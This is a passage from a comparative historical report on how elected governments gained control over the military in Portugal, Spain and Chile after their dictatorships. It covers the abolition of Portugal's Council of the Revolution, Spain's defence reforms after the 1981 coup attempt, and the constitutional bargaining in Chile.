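Carrilho seems right that the Council seldom intervened, and Freitas do Amaral seems right that it mattered a great deal to the governments it stopped. The banking reform, for example, was central to the alliance's programme. Counting vetoes, like counting coups, can also understate a body's power. Ministers may drop proposals they expect to lose, and nobody seems to have counted those.

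### Finding two thirds

The centre-right had been calling for the Council's abolition since 1978, and a speaker at a party congress that December called it a "postponed dead body". The Democratic Alliance won a majority in the early election of December 1979, but the new parliament still belonged to the first four-year term and could not amend the constitution. The alliance therefore had to win again in October 1980. It took 134 of the 250 seats, more than thirty short of the two thirds needed for an amendment.

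All the large parties except the Communists were willing to abolish the Council. The alliance also wanted to remove the constitution's commitment to socialism and its ban on privatising firms that the revolution had nationalised, but the Socialists did not. The alliance therefore planned to bypass parliament with a referendum, which was legally doubtful and needed a president willing to allow it. To run against Eanes, the alliance chose its own general, António Soares Carneiro. Rato interprets this choice as a signal to the officers that the end of their political role would not bring reprisals.

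The threat of a referendum led the Socialists to back Eanes, although Soares disliked him and withdrew his personal support. In mid-1980 the two sides agreed that there would be no referendum and that Eanes would not interfere in the content of the revision. If he won, he would give up the post of chief of the general staff. In return the Socialists promised not to propose limits on the president's powers in their own draft. Sá Carneiro and his defence minister, Adelino Amaro da Costa, the first civilian in that post since 1974, died in an air crash on 4 December 1980. Three days later Eanes beat Soares Carneiro by 56 per cent to 40.

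Without a sympathetic president, the alliance had to bargain with the Socialists. That became possible in May 1981, when Soares won control of his party against a faction that wanted to honour the agreement with Eanes in every detail. The leaders settled a deal at the end of April 1982. The alliance left the economic clauses largely alone, and in return the Socialists accepted the abolition of the Council, a military that answered to the government alone, and a weaker president. The president could no longer hold the government politically responsible to him, though he could dissolve parliament more freely.

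By now Eanes had kept his side of the 1980 agreement and left the general staff, but the party that had promised to leave his powers alone was helping to reduce them. This was a small instance of the commitment problem, since the president had acted first. He said through a spokesman that he opposed the deal and reserved the right to take whatever measures he saw fit, but did not specify any. Members of the Council repeated the message. The Communists called two general strikes in 1982, and few people joined them.

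Freitas do Amaral, who had taken over the defence ministry, invited his French counterpart, the Socialist Charles Hernu, to Lisbon to show that the democratic left in Europe approved. Two members of the Council told Hernu that if the revision and the planned defence law went ahead, they would return to the streets and carry out another 25 April. On the last day of the visit, a very worried Hernu took Freitas do Amaral aside at the French embassy and said that the situation was about to explode. Freitas do Amaral replied that the two men were trying to frighten the government into concessions and that nothing would happen.

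Nothing came of the threat. Freitas do Amaral is the only source for the story, which he told eighteen years later without naming the two officers, so it is weak evidence of a real plot. If they were among the fourteen appointed councillors, as seems likely, they had no troops of their own and would have had to persuade commanders whom Eanes and the service chiefs had chosen. The same threat from a councillor in July 1976 would have been much harder to dismiss.

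Parliament approved the revision on 12 August 1982 with 195 votes, well above two thirds. Eanes signed it on 24 September, and the Council ceased to exist when the revision took effect that autumn. The Council's power to judge laws went to a new Constitutional Court, which began work in April 1983.

Freitas do Amaral believes that the size of the majority was decisive. He and Balsemão, the prime minister, had decided from the start to settle the appointment of commanders and similar questions with the main opposition party. If the alliance had relied on its own votes, he thinks, the reform would have failed and civilian control would have come years later. He had an obvious interest in this account, but under the constitution he had little choice but to seek opposition votes to abolish the Council. The broad majority also mattered for the defence law that followed, although that was an ordinary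 statute.

### The defence law, and what officers kept

Abolishing the Council left open who would run the armed forces. While drafting the National Defence Law, Freitas do Amaral consulted the military through more than ten lectures and debates at its colleges and repeated meetings with the service chiefs. When the Council invited him to explain the draft, the cabinet unanimously forbade him to go, which he still thinks was a mistake.

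He argued that the president, parliament and government should each have the same authority over the armed forces as over any other part of the state. In practice this put the services under a defence minister who answered to parliament. Many of Eanes's supporters, including a wing of the Socialist party, had wanted the services to answer directly to the president. The law also narrowed the definition of defence to exclude the idea of an "internal enemy", a common pretext for military intervention in politics.

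Eanes vetoed the law in November 1982. Carrilho quotes his objections that it turned the defence minister into a minister of the armed forces and restricted soldiers' individual rights beyond what the constitution allowed. Eanes also feared that politicians would make the services a tool of their parties. Parliament passed the law again, unchanged, on 11 December. The alliance and the Socialists together had more than the two thirds they needed, and the Communists voted against.

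The table shows who held each right at three points in the process.

| Right | Early 1976 | After Eanes's decrees of August 1976 | After the laws of 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the service chiefs | Council of the Revolution | President, after hearing the Council | President, on the government's proposal |
| Making military law | Council | Council, on drafts from the general staffs | Parliament and government |
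| Judging whether laws were constitutional | Council | Council | Constitutional Court, from 1983 |
| Promotions to general | Council, with the services | Services proposed, Council could refuse | Required the government's involvement |
| Promotions up to colonel | Armed forces | Armed forces | Armed forces |

The last row was deliberate. Freitas do Amaral let the services keep every promotion up to colonel, or captain in the navy, because he did not want to go from complete self-government to complete government control in one step. He thinks this helps explain why the officers accepted the law. The services also kept some influence over the top posts because, according to Carrilho, the government would choose from names put to it.

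It is less clear how much difference the law made at first. The historian Kenneth Maxwell, whom Rato quotes, judged the reforms largely cosmetic and dated effective civilian control to the early 1990s. Rato mostly agrees that the ministry was weak but thinks the law created the framework in which control could develop. By this report's test, the officers had clearly lost the right to make military law, because the text had changed, parliament had overridden a general's veto, and the armed forces had complied. The evidence on the choice of commanders is thinner. Freitas do Amaral cites no early case in which a minister imposed a chief the services did not want, so it is hard to say when the government's new right became more than a formality.

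### Officers on both sides

Castaño argues that the dispute was between people who wanted to keep the existing arrangement and people who wanted the military under civilian authority, with officers and civilians on both sides. He thinks historians should not describe it as a contest between civilians who wanted control and officers who clung to privilege. The evidence for this is good up to about 1980. A general separated Council seats from military commands. In 1978 the head of the air force told the Council that it must not give an opening to any action based on guns, and in 1980 the new head of the army publicly blamed some councillors for the Council's poor image. The Communists, a civilian party, defended the Council to the end.

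Officers who wanted politics out of the barracks did not necessarily want ministers to control the armed forces. Eanes's plans of December 1975 had kept a political role for the armed forces as an institution. Rato describes that role as a defence against the parties, which the officers suspected of wanting to use the services for their own ends. Eanes still had the same worry when he vetoed the defence law seven years later. He had subordinated the Council's captains to the military hierarchy, and the hierarchy to an elected president who was himself a general. The parties then voted against his wishes to subordinate the hierarchy to a minister. Castaño's claim therefore explains very well why the army was obedient by 1982, but less well why it came to obey a minister.

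He also argues that Portugal needed the delay, because the Council gave the revolutionaries an outlet and abolishing it early would probably have provoked a strong reaction with unpredictable consequences. Nobody can test this, but it fits what happened in August 1976, when Council officers who commanded troops gave up their commands and kept their seats. If Eanes had asked for the commands and the seats at once, the officers would have had much more to fight for and troops to fight with.

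Castaño (2025), in *A revisão constitucional de 1982, a extinção do Conselho da Revolução*, finds that the Council's abolition was not a given, even though the 1976 pact had said when revision could begin, and that both military and civilian circles tried to derail the revision. The events of 1980 to 1982 support him. The referendum plan could have turned the revision into a constitutional crisis. Soares could also have lost his party congress, and then there would have been no two-thirds majority and the Council would have continued by default.

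The last opportunity to stop the revision came in July 1982. At a Council meeting on the 14th, several members wanted Eanes to dissolve parliament, which the Communists and a small allied party also wanted. Dissolution would have interrupted the revision, and only a newly elected parliament could have resumed it. Eanes let the vote go ahead, although he disapproved of the text and the Socialists had gone back on part of their bargain with him.

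## Spain: rebuilding the chain of command after the failed coup of 1981

Spain had no council like Portugal's to abolish, but it was unclear who gave the generals their orders. Adolfo Suárez, prime minister from 1976 to 1981, had not settled this when part of the army attempted a coup in February 1981. A Socialist government settled it in January 1984 by amending a few articles of an existing law.

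### A ministry without command

Under Franco, the army, navy and air force each had their own ministry. Narcís Serra, the Socialist defence minister from 1982 to 1991, described the old system in a lecture at Oxford. According to his *La política española de defensa* (1986), the services controlled their own money and legal affairs and accepted no decision they had not prepared themselves.

In February 1977 Suárez's government created a board of joint chiefs, in which the heads of the three services sat under a president. *La Junta de Jefes de Estado Mayor*, by Galarza Sánchez, the general who presided over the board, calls it the highest collective body in the military chain of command. In July the government merged the three service ministries into a single Ministry of Defence. ACAMI's *Ministerio de Defensa de España y su evolución* (2024), from a Spanish academy of military studies, gives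 much of the credit to General Manuel Gutiérrez Mellado, who pushed the merger through from inside the army in barely a year.

The services lost two of their three places in cabinet, but their chiefs gained a command structure that no minister headed. Serra explains that the designers wanted to keep the political and military organisations separate. That had an obvious appeal for a government trying to get officers out of politics, but it also kept ministers away from the troops.

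The constitution did not help much, because article 8 gives the armed forces the mission of defending the constitutional order without specifying who decides when that order is in danger. The article resembles the guarantor clause in Chile. Parliament tried to fill in the details with Organic Law 6/1980, which, as an organic law, needed an absolute majority in the lower house. The cabinet had adopted the bill in August 1979, according to Congreso de los Diputados' *Ley Orgánica 6/1980* (1980), and it became law eleven months later.

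The 1980 law put the government in charge of defence policy but left the joint chiefs at the top of the military chain of command. The prime minister was supposed to direct a war without clear authority over the forces that would fight it, and the defence minister's relationship to the chiefs was almost as vague. One result was that the services drew up plans that cost far more than the state could pay, according to *El fin del «problema militar»* (Navajas Zubeldia, 2011), a history of Socialist defence policy.

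In 1986 Serra credited the law with starting to normalise relations between government and army, but he later told an interviewer that it had left "no role for the government". The later judgement is too harsh, because ministers had the right to set policy, although they had no reliable way to make a general carry it out.

### The night of 23 February

Suárez resigned in January 1981. On the evening of 23 February, parliament was voting on his successor, Leopoldo Calvo-Sotelo, when Lieutenant-Colonel Antonio Tejero led more than 150 members of the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, into the chamber. They fired into the ceiling and held the deputies and the cabinet hostage. Lieutenant-General Jaime Milans del Bosch, who commanded the Valencia military region, sent tanks into the city. Other soldiers, under orders to shoot to kill, took over the headquarters of the national broadcaster.

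The plotters needed other commanders to join, and their best argument was that the King backed the coup. Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026) notes that Tejero, Milans and a third leader, General Alfonso Armada, all claimed to speak for him. Juan Carlos was Franco's chosen heir and the formal supreme commander, so officers who would never have followed Tejero might have followed the King.

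Juan Carlos ended that hope on television in the early hours of the 24th. He appeared in full uniform, and *España desclasifica los archivos del golpe de Estado fallido de 1981* (Horowitz) recounts that he urged the armed forces to reject the coup and respect the constitution. Minutes later he spoke to Milans by telephone. *Declassification of papers on Spain's 1981 coup gives new insights* (de las Heras, 2026) reports that Juan Carlos told Milans no coup could "hide behind the King" and ordered him to withdraw his units. The broadcast created the kind of common knowledge that Singh thinks decides coups, but it worked against the plotters. Tejero surrendered seventeen hours after entering the chamber.

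These details come partly from files that the Spanish government declassified in February 2026. The files also suggest that intelligence agents were involved, but contain no proof that the King had approved the coup. Historians still argue about who knew what beforehand, and *Tres versiones sobre el golpe del 23-F… o alguna más* (Castro Berrojo, 2015) reviews several competing accounts. Whichever account is right, the commanders were waiting to hear from the King. The elected ministers were Tejero's prisoners, and the constitution had been in force for just over two years.

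### The trials and NATO

Calvo-Sotelo took office two days later, and his government left the trial of the plotters to the ordinary military courts. In June 1982 the highest military court sentenced Milans and Tejero to thirty years in prison but gave Armada, who had hoped to head the post-coup government, only six.

A military court of Armada's fellow officers sentenced him to six years for his part in the coup. The government appealed to the civilian Supreme Court, which it could do only because parliament had reformed the military code three months before the coup. On 22 April 1983 the Supreme Court raised Armada's sentence to thirty years and lengthened several others. Military courts matter to a government that fears coups because the punishment a plotter faces if he fails depends on who tries him.

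The officers accepted the result. Lieutenant-General Federico Gómez de Salazar, who had presided over the military court, told *El País* shortly before the ruling that whatever the Supreme Court did would be right. Navajas Zubeldia's *«No más golpes de Estado»* collects the newspaper's headlines, which also show the limits of the punishment. Twelve convicted men faced expulsion from the army in April 1983, but seven others had left prison in February, and two majors convicted over the coup were still serving in 1985, when the ministry assigned them compulsory postings. After some pardons, the government hinted in December 1984 that there would be no more.

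Spain joined NATO on 30 May 1982, a few days before the military court gave its verdict. Calvo-Sotelo had announced the plan in parliament before Tejero's coup attempt, so it did not begin as a response to the coup. People often describe it that way because membership gave officers a foreign enemy to prepare for and foreign colleagues to learn from. The attempt may still have made NATO more attractive as a way of keeping the army busy.

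Another group planned a coup for 27 October 1982, the day before the general election, but the authorities broke up the plot in time. Navajas Zubeldia concludes that the failure of the 1981 coup had not worked as a vaccine against further attempts.

### Serra's slow start

The Socialists won that election with 202 of the 350 seats, and Felipe González made Serra, then mayor of Barcelona, his defence minister. According to Navajas Zubeldia, the party had no worked-out military policy beyond "no more coups". Many officers thought the Socialists were coming to destroy them. They remembered Manuel Azaña, the minister who had cut the officer corps quickly and openly in the early 1930s, and Serra took care not to resemble him. The defence ministry spoke of "modernisation" and avoided the word "reform".

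He also kept several officers who had served the previous minister, and gave no special role to officers known as democrats. This must have galled members of the Democratic Military Union, which had secretly opposed the dictatorship from inside the army. Miguel Silva, one of the officers who stayed on, recalled that Serra wanted professional support and "no political complicity". Officers who suspected a purge could see that the new minister was not promoting his friends.

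The Basque separatist group ETA made patience difficult. It killed officers to provoke the army into intervening in politics, and it murdered General Víctor Lago, who had opposed the 1981 coup, before the new government took office. González and Serra visited his armoured division, the Brunete, on 8 December. After ETA killed Captain Alberto Martín Barrios in October 1983, some commanders asked for an army unit to fight terrorism. The government refused, Serra said, because sending in the army would support ETA's claim to be at war with the Spanish state. Navajas Zubeldia adds that it would have drawn the army further into politics.

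That same month the cabinet approved the bill that put the armed forces under the prime minister. The main steps that followed were:

| Step | Date | What the officers lost | What they received or kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic Law 1/1984 | January 1984 | The joint chiefs' place at the head of the chain of command | A single chief of the defence staff; the joint chiefs stayed on as advisers |
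| New structure for the ministry | 1984–85 | Decisions on budget, procurement, personnel and schooling | New equipment programmes |
| Officer cuts | Army from December 1984; navy and air force from February 1986 | About 8,300 posts | Higher pay from June 1984; early exit on full pay |
| Reform of military justice | 1985–89 | Jurisdiction over civilians; commanders' role in the courts | Separate courts for strictly military offences |
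| Personnel law (17/1989) | July 1989 | A separate schooling system for each service | Military academies; military status for the Civil Guard |

### The law of January 1984

The new law was short and passed in ten weeks. *Ley Orgánica 1/1984* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1984) gave the prime minister the authority to "order, coordinate and direct" the armed forces and put the defence minister in charge of personnel policy, military education and spending programmes. The joint chiefs, who had headed the military chain of command, became an advisory body. The king remained supreme commander, but the law now specified which elected official could give the forces orders.

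The law also created a chief of the defence staff, an officer who worked directly for the minister on operations and could run them in wartime. Serra says the old system diluted responsibility in committees and he wanted identifiable people to take decisions. A single chief also makes disobedience easier to see, because when a committee of equals delays an order, a minister may not know whom to dismiss.

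In a less noticed change, the new law let the cabinet redraw the country's military regions, which the old law had fixed. Milans had been able to occupy Valencia because he commanded one of these regions.

Resistance was mostly political. Serra admitted in October 1983 that some officers wanted more autonomy. The conservative opposition, Popular Alliance, first supported the bill, then broke with the government in committee and tried in the Senate to reduce the prime minister's military powers. The Socialists had the votes to pass the bill alone. The King also helped by asking officers, in the first week of January 1984, to cooperate with the government's reforms "without doubts or reservations".

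Within a week of the law's publication, the cabinet replaced every member of the joint chiefs' board and appointed Admiral Ángel Liberal as the first chief of the defence staff. Serra changed the high command again in 1986 and 1989. He thought it useful that the chiefs had changed three times while he remained minister.

People who were there disagree about how willingly the army accepted reform. Julio Busquets, a former officer who sat in parliament for the Socialists, argued that the reform was possible because the high command distrusted politicians less than it had in 1979. Jesús del Olmo, an officer whom Serra had kept, remembered resistance as "still fierce" and thought it eased only in 1985 or 1986. Both could be right if the top generals came round before the rest of the officer corps. From 1984 Serra chose those generals, so their cooperation reveals little about the officers below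 them.

A better test is how officers responded to a decision they disliked. In March 1986 *El País* reported that the government had taken some of the services' power over promotions, and that a general had failed to get one. The next day it reported that an officer named Yrayzoz had formally asked to move to the reserve. If he was the same man, as seems likely, a minister had denied him a promotion the army expected, and he responded by asking to leave active service. This is a single case pieced together from headlines, but Portugal's first years under its defence law lack evidence of this kind.

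### Money, careers and barracks

Once the chain of command was clear, Serra divided the ministry into three parts. The chief of the defence staff led the military part, a secretary of state took charge of money, weapons purchases and buildings, and an under-secretary took charge of personnel and military education. Serra says that many decisions in these areas had until then seemed to belong exclusively to the military command. The ministry had no headquarters building of its own until early 1985.

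Planning changed in the same way. In July 1984 González signed the first National Defence Directive, which set the goals. The ministry then turned these into programmes and capped the cost of each. Before this, the services had planned first and left the state to find the money. In return for losing control, the services received benefits such as a part in European projects for a fighter aircraft and a frigate.

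In June 1984, before it shrank the army, the government raised military salaries to bring them into line with the civil service. Sergeants received a rise of 15.5 per cent and lieutenant-generals and admirals 33.2 per cent, so the largest rises went to the officers with the most power to obstruct reform. Serra recalled persuading his cabinet colleagues by arguing that a government about to shrink the army should properly pay those who stayed.

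The cuts began that December. The government planned to reduce the army's officers and sergeants by about 15 per cent and those of the navy and air force by 8 per cent, from 66,505 in total to 58,223. Nobody had to leave at once. Men could choose to enter a new status, the transitional reserve, which kept their pay at the level they would have had in active service and offered the chance of one more promotion. Serra claimed that it was well received. Press figures support this, since about 1,200 men had applied by the beginning of August, against an army target of 1,400 departures for 1985.

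Under the rule for when officers intervene, the pay rise and the reserve made obedience worth more. Paying first also avoided the commitment problem. The exit scheme removed some of the people with the most to resent, but it was expensive. In November 1985 *El País* reported that salaries were growing at the expense of modernisation, although Serra was aiming to cut personnel's share of the budget from the 52 per cent he had found to 40.

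Franco's forces had garrisons in every large city because their main task was to control the population. Serra's ministry disbanded the units meant for territorial control and moved the rest to large bases outside the towns. It also shortened military service to twelve months and planned to reduce the army from 275,000 men to 195,000. Serra justified these changes as a matter of efficiency. They probably did make the army better at fighting, and they also made a repeat of Valencia harder to organise.

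Navajas Zubeldia finds that the trend in military spending clearly changed later, in 1986, and Serra described the following years as years of cuts. Officers who had accepted the reforms hoping for a richer army had some reason to feel misled, but by then the minister controlled both the budget and their promotions.

### Who judges a rebel

Franco's military code of 1945 gave military courts authority well beyond military matters. The 1980 reform aimed mainly to stop them from trying civilians. Serra says that between 1983 and 1989 he instead wanted to end military justice as an independent centre of power inside the judiciary.

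Parliament passed a new disciplinary law in November 1985 and a new military penal code in December. These laws confined military courts to strictly military offences and separated commanding soldiers from judging them. Officers kept a specialised legal system, and those punished by the government could now appeal to the Supreme Court. Serra claimed in March 1986 that senior commanders wanted the next stage, reform of the courts themselves, which he finished in 1989.

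Jurisdiction over peacetime rebellion moved to the ordinary courts on 1 June 1986, so a future plotter like Armada could not count on being tried by generals. The drafters had also agreed that anyone who reported a planned rebellion would go unpunished, which gave every conspirator a reason to betray the plot early and made recruiting riskier.

Conspiracies continued while parliament worked on the laws. Navajas Zubeldia mentions an attempted attack in A Coruña in June 1985 and a last set of plots in 1986. In May 1986 prosecutors accused an officer named De Meer of conspiring to rebel, three weeks before military courts lost jurisdiction over the offence. *El País* called it a crude conspiracy. None of the later plots put soldiers on the streets, and they seem to have involved far fewer commanders than the 1981 coup attempt.

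### The personnel law of 1989

Law 17/1989 brought the rules for professional soldiers into one statute. It organised military education as a single system and connected it to the civilian one, to bring the values taught in the academies closer to those of Spanish society. Busquets considered the law deeply reformist in purpose, but pointed out that the government had put off dealing with several of these problems out of prudence.

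Military education took longest to reform. The ministry admitted in 1993 that it was still reforming advanced military courses, and Navajas Zubeldia thinks the work remained unfinished in 1996. The law also confirmed that members of the Civil Guard, Tejero's old force, were soldiers, which he considers probably unconstitutional. Even so, he dates the end of Spain's military transition to 1989, and he and Busquets agree that the legal transition had ended in 1984.

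### Serra's case for a fixed order

Serra later turned his experience into advice for other countries. *Controlling the Armed Forces in Democratic Transitions* (Serra, 2002) divides establishing civilian control into two stages. Civilians first stop the armed forces from intervening in politics, then take over defence policy and the direction of the forces.

He argues for this order because he thinks armies that lose power retreat into their own organisation and defend it against any outside regulation. A government that begins with promotions or academies therefore attacks where the officers are most united, before it has the authority to win. It should first define who commands, make military decision-making bodies advisory, and take the police and intelligence services out of military hands. It can then move on to budgets, courts and careers.

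In between, officers can move through five positions. At first they may see themselves as guardians of the nation who stand above politics. Later they may only veto particular policies, or defend their own autonomy. Then they accept civilian supremacy in principle but disobey some orders, and finally they obey. Serra's list helps a minister judge what kind of resistance to expect next.

*The Military Transition*, a review of Serra's 2010 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, reports his advice on how to carry out reform. Ministers should ask the generals for their opinions but never negotiate with them, because an army that negotiates is an independent power. The political parties should agree among themselves on military reform, so that none seeks the officers' support. He considers a civilian-led ministry the most important step and control of money the best tool.

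Spain did not follow this scheme exactly. Serra's 2002 paper places the appointment of a civilian minister in the second stage, but civilians had already led the ministry for several years before 1984. Military justice reform also belongs to the second stage, yet Spain began it in 1980. The party consensus that Serra recommends broke down over the most important law. The Spanish record does support the narrower claim that the government settled who commanded before it began to seriously reform pay, posts and courts.

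Serra told an Oxford audience in 1986 that reform had sped up after 1982 because democracy was by then secure enough to allow it. He did not credit the people in charge with greater ability. If he was right, the order of the steps mattered partly because each one waited for better conditions, and a minister who followed the same order in a weaker democracy might not get the same result.

### The King, the failed coup and the outside anchors

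The King has the strongest claim to credit for the coup's failure on the night of 23 February 1981. He also has some claim to credit for the reform, which he publicly backed in January 1984. But his success in 1981 exposed the problem that the reform had to solve, since officers who obey a king but ignore a cabinet are not under civilian control. If the government had relied on him afterwards, the army's loyalty would have depended on one man's opinions.

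The failed coup also helped because it exposed the leading conspirators, who went to prison, and showed undecided officers that a coup could end badly. But it doesn't explain why plots continued until 1986, or why the joint chiefs still headed the chain of command nearly three years after Tejero's surrender. The Socialists' large majority, which no earlier government had enjoyed, seems at least as important to the law of 1984.

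NATO's effect is harder to isolate. Serra's party had opposed joining, so his later judgment that it was a good decision carries some weight. He credited joining with changing the army's doctrine and organisation and modernising its thinking. These changes affected what officers prepared for, but they could happen without making officers obey the government. NATO had tolerated a dictatorship in Portugal and a military government in Turkey, so Spanish officers had little reason to think that a coup would end Spain's membership.

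Exclusion from the European Community was a more credible threat. The Community admitted only democracies, and Spain was negotiating entry throughout the years of the main reforms, before joining on 1 January 1986. A junta would have lost the chance to join and would have had to govern a poorer and angrier country. The prospect of membership may have discouraged a coup, but it does not explain the content of Serra's laws, because the Community did not ask Spain to rearrange its chain of command, as the European Union later asked Turkey to.

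Time abroad may have been a third kind of outside influence. Del Olmo recalled that the officers who saw most clearly that the forces had to change were those who had been abroad, mostly in the navy and to some extent the air force. That contact began well before 1982, and it may have prepared some officers for reform regardless of the treaties Spain signed.

NATO membership gave the Spanish military less contact with its allies in the 1980s than one might expect. In the referendum of March 1986, the Socialists, who now wanted to stay in the alliance, asked voters to approve membership on condition that Spain remained outside its integrated military structure. Spain agreed to join that structure only under the conservative government elected in 1996. By then, Serra had changed the high command three times.

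## Chile: trading amendments under a constitution built to resist change

In Chile, by contrast, no president could dismiss a service chief on his own authority until 2005. The 1980 constitution forbade it, and the right-wing parties had enough votes in the Senate to block any amendment. Elected governments had to use their existing powers to get what obedience they could from the military, and they amended the constitution only when the right wanted changes too.

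### What the constitution protected

Eight lawyers chosen by the junta began drafting the constitution days after the 1973 coup and met in private for five years. Voters approved it in September 1980 by an official count of 67 per cent to 30, when the government had banned political parties, censored the press and kept no register of voters (Montes and Vial 2005, *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile*).

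Transitional clauses covered the years of military rule until 1990. The permanent clauses, meant for elected governments, protected the officers in four ways:

- **Commanders.** The president could dismiss the head of the army, navy, air force or Carabineros (the national police) only if the National Security Council agreed.
- **The Council.** The four chiefs outnumbered the three civilians, who were the president of the republic and the presidents of the Senate and the Supreme Court. The Council could object to any act of a state body that it thought endangered national security or the institutional order. Chilean administrative law uses the same verb when an auditor denies an act legal effect, so Montes and Vial read the clause as a military veto.
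- **The Senate.** Nine of the 35 senators held appointed seats. The Council chose four former service chiefs, the Supreme Court chose two of its former judges and a former comptroller general (the state's chief auditor), and the president chose a former minister and a former university rector.
- **Amendment.** Most changes needed three fifths of both houses, and some needed two thirds. For the chapters on the armed forces and the Council, two successive Congresses also had to agree.

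Each protection made the others harder to remove. A president who wanted to dismiss a commander needed another commander to vote for the dismissal, even if every civilian on the Council supported it.

However, the two-Congress rule did not cover the chapter on amendment itself, so a later Congress could in principle have relaxed the amendment rules and then rewritten the military clauses. Negotiators noticed this gap in 1989.

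### The package of 1989

Pinochet lost the plebiscite of October 1988 by 55 per cent to 43. Ten days later the Concertación, an alliance of centre and left parties that included the Christian Democrats and the Socialists, called for constitutional reform. It wanted a fully elected Congress, a constitution that was easier to amend, more civilians on the Council, military commanders who could be removed, and an end to article 8, which banned Marxist parties.

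Pinochet wanted no reform, but his civilian allies would soon have to win elections. National Renewal, the more moderate of the two right-wing parties, proposed reforms close to the opposition's. In January 1989 the party and the opposition set up a joint commission of ten constitutional experts, who worked in secret for two months. Their report in April recommended abolishing appointed senators except for former presidents, electing Congress by proportional representation, giving civilians a majority on the Council and dropping the two-Congress rule.

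The government made its own offer at the end of April, after the whole cabinet had resigned. The cabinet apparently resigned because Pinochet thought his interior minister was conceding too much. The offer listed nineteen "improvements" but did not change the Senate and kept the two-Congress rule for some chapters. Aylwin, who spoke for the Concertación, rejected it, and the government broke off the talks.

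National Renewal worked out the compromise on 10 May. It kept the appointed senators but increased the number of elected ones. The two-Congress rule would go, and in exchange amending the most sensitive chapters would require a two-thirds vote instead of three fifths. The Concertación accepted on 30 May, and Pinochet announced the agreement on television that night. In the referendum of 30 July, 85 per cent voted in favour.

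The regime gave up the ban on Marxist parties, the two-Congress rule and the officers' majority on the Council, which the comptroller general joined as an eighth member. Its nine appointed senators would now sit in a Senate of 47 instead of 35. The opposition gave up its demands for a fully elected Senate, proportional elections and removable commanders. It also accepted that the outgoing government's rules on military promotions and careers would become an organic law, which only four sevenths of each house could change. The package closed the gap in the amendment chapter by putting that chapter under the two-thirds rule too.

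Heiss and Navia (2007), in *You Win Some, You Lose Some*, describe a trade in which the military gave up its controls on political parties and became more independent of civilians than the 1980 constitution had made it. They argue that the opposition could accept or reject the dictatorship's proposals but not modify them. Only the junta could amend the constitution, but the opposition's refusal in April led to a better offer in May, which suggests that it had more influence than this account implies.

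Montes and Vial think the Concertación probably missed a chance to get much more. It had just won a plebiscite, and Pinochet lacked the support at home and abroad to halt the transition. But he had threatened to do so if anyone touched his men, and nobody could be sure he was bluffing. Montes and Vial also suggest that the Concertación settled for less partly because a Senate dominated by the right would block the wage and welfare demands that the new government could not afford to meet, and would take the blame. They cite no evidence for this, so it remains a guess.

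### How the Senate blocked reform

After 1989, nineteen districts elected 38 senators, two each. The leading list in a district won both seats only if it got more than twice as many votes as the runner-up. Otherwise the top two lists won one each, so a coalition with slightly more than a third of the vote could win half the seats. The districts also favoured the countryside. The original plan had given two of the 26 elected seats to the capital's region, where about 40 per cent of Chileans live, and two to a region of about 120,000 people.

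In December 1989 the Concertación won 22 elected Senate seats and the right won 16. The table shows how many votes the Concertación lacked if none of the nine appointed senators supported it.

| | With the appointed senators | Elected senators only |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 47 | 38 |
| Votes needed for three fifths | 29 | 23 |
| Concertación's shortfall | 7 | 1 |
| Votes needed for two thirds, as for the military clauses | 32 | 26 |
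| Concertación's shortfall | 10 | 4 |

The electoral system alone would have given the right a narrow veto over ordinary amendments, and the appointed senators gave it a comfortable margin. To reach 29 votes on its own, the Concertación would have had to win both seats in ten of the nineteen districts.

Montes and Vial count at least four attempts to remove the authoritarian clauses under Aylwin and his successor, Eduardo Frei. All failed for lack of votes from the right, particularly from the Independent Democratic Union (UDI), the party closer to Pinochet. Aylwin proposed that a president should be able to dismiss a commander, needing only to hear him first, and to retire any other officer. Congress rejected both ideas. Frei's government tried to use the officers' wish to end the human-rights cases in negotiations, but it also lacked the votes.

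Many Chilean officers thought that the Spanish military had given way too quickly, according to Martínez Sarrasague's *Subordinación militar al poder civil y "enclaves autoritarios" en Chile* (2008). When Frei's government proposed in 1997 to move some cases from military to civilian courts, the officers objected that its proposal resembled the Spanish reform of 1985, and the government dropped the bill.

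### The shows of force of 1990 and 1993

The army twice threatened Aylwin's government with a display of troops, both times because of an investigation involving Pinochet's family. In 1990 a congressional committee was investigating the army's purchase of a defence company that belonged to Pinochet's son. Around the same time the government, through the defence minister, Patricio Rojas, explored whether Pinochet might retire. The army took this as pressure on its commander. On 19 and 20 December it mobilised troops throughout the country without telling any civilian authority, calling the operation a "security and liaison exercise". Aylwin summoned Pinochet to the presidential palace to explain himself.

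In May 1993, when new inquiries into the purchase seemed likely, the army's generals met at headquarters in combat dress while their units went on alert. Chileans call this episode the *boinazo*, after the soldiers' berets.

The 1990 exercise gave ministers alarming evidence about p in the rule for when officers intervene, because it showed that units across the country would move on Pinochet's order. It is less clear what the army gained. The committee's final report did not expressly mention Pinochet's part in the affair, and he kept his command. But officers also wanted Rojas dismissed, and Aylwin kept him. Neither episode won the armed forces a new right.

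### Promotions and money

Aylwin's ministers looked for powers that the drafters had overlooked. Under the organic law on the armed forces, the service chiefs "proposed" promotions and retirements and the president "ordered" them. The president could not pick his own generals, but he did not have to sign the chiefs' proposals. An officer whose promotion he did not sign could be overtaken by his juniors and then had to retire. Martínez Sarrasague reports that no officer implicated in human-rights abuses was promoted under Aylwin, and that the chiefs began to propose more acceptable names.

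The government also treated the guaranteed minimum for the military budget as a maximum. Because the economy was growing, the armed forces' share of it shrank, from 2.70 per cent of national output in 1990 to 1.83 per cent in 1994, according to defence ministry figures that Martínez Sarrasague cites. Their share of the state budget fell from 15.6 to 10.25 per cent. The officers had no single cut to resist, since they received exactly the minimum their own law guaranteed, and copper money still paid for new equipment.

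Frei, who took office in 1994, was more flexible about promotions and gave officers a part in writing defence policy, which led to Chile's first defence white paper in 1997. Martínez Sarrasague judges that this cooperation did more for civilian authority than Aylwin's confrontations. The comparison is not quite fair to Aylwin, because Pinochet headed the army throughout Aylwin's presidency but not during the last two years of Frei's. Officers may also have cooperated with Frei partly because Aylwin had shown them that a president could end their careers.

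Informal power could not always remove a chief who refused to go. In March 1994 Frei asked General Rodolfo Stange, the head of the Carabineros, to retire after a court case implicated seventeen members of his force in the murder of three Communists. Stange declined, as the law allowed, and left in 1995, when it suited him. That year, after the courts convicted General Manuel Contreras, who had run Pinochet's secret police, the army moved him to a naval hospital before his arrest order came. Three hundred officers visited his imprisoned co-defendant in protest, but Contreras still went to prison.

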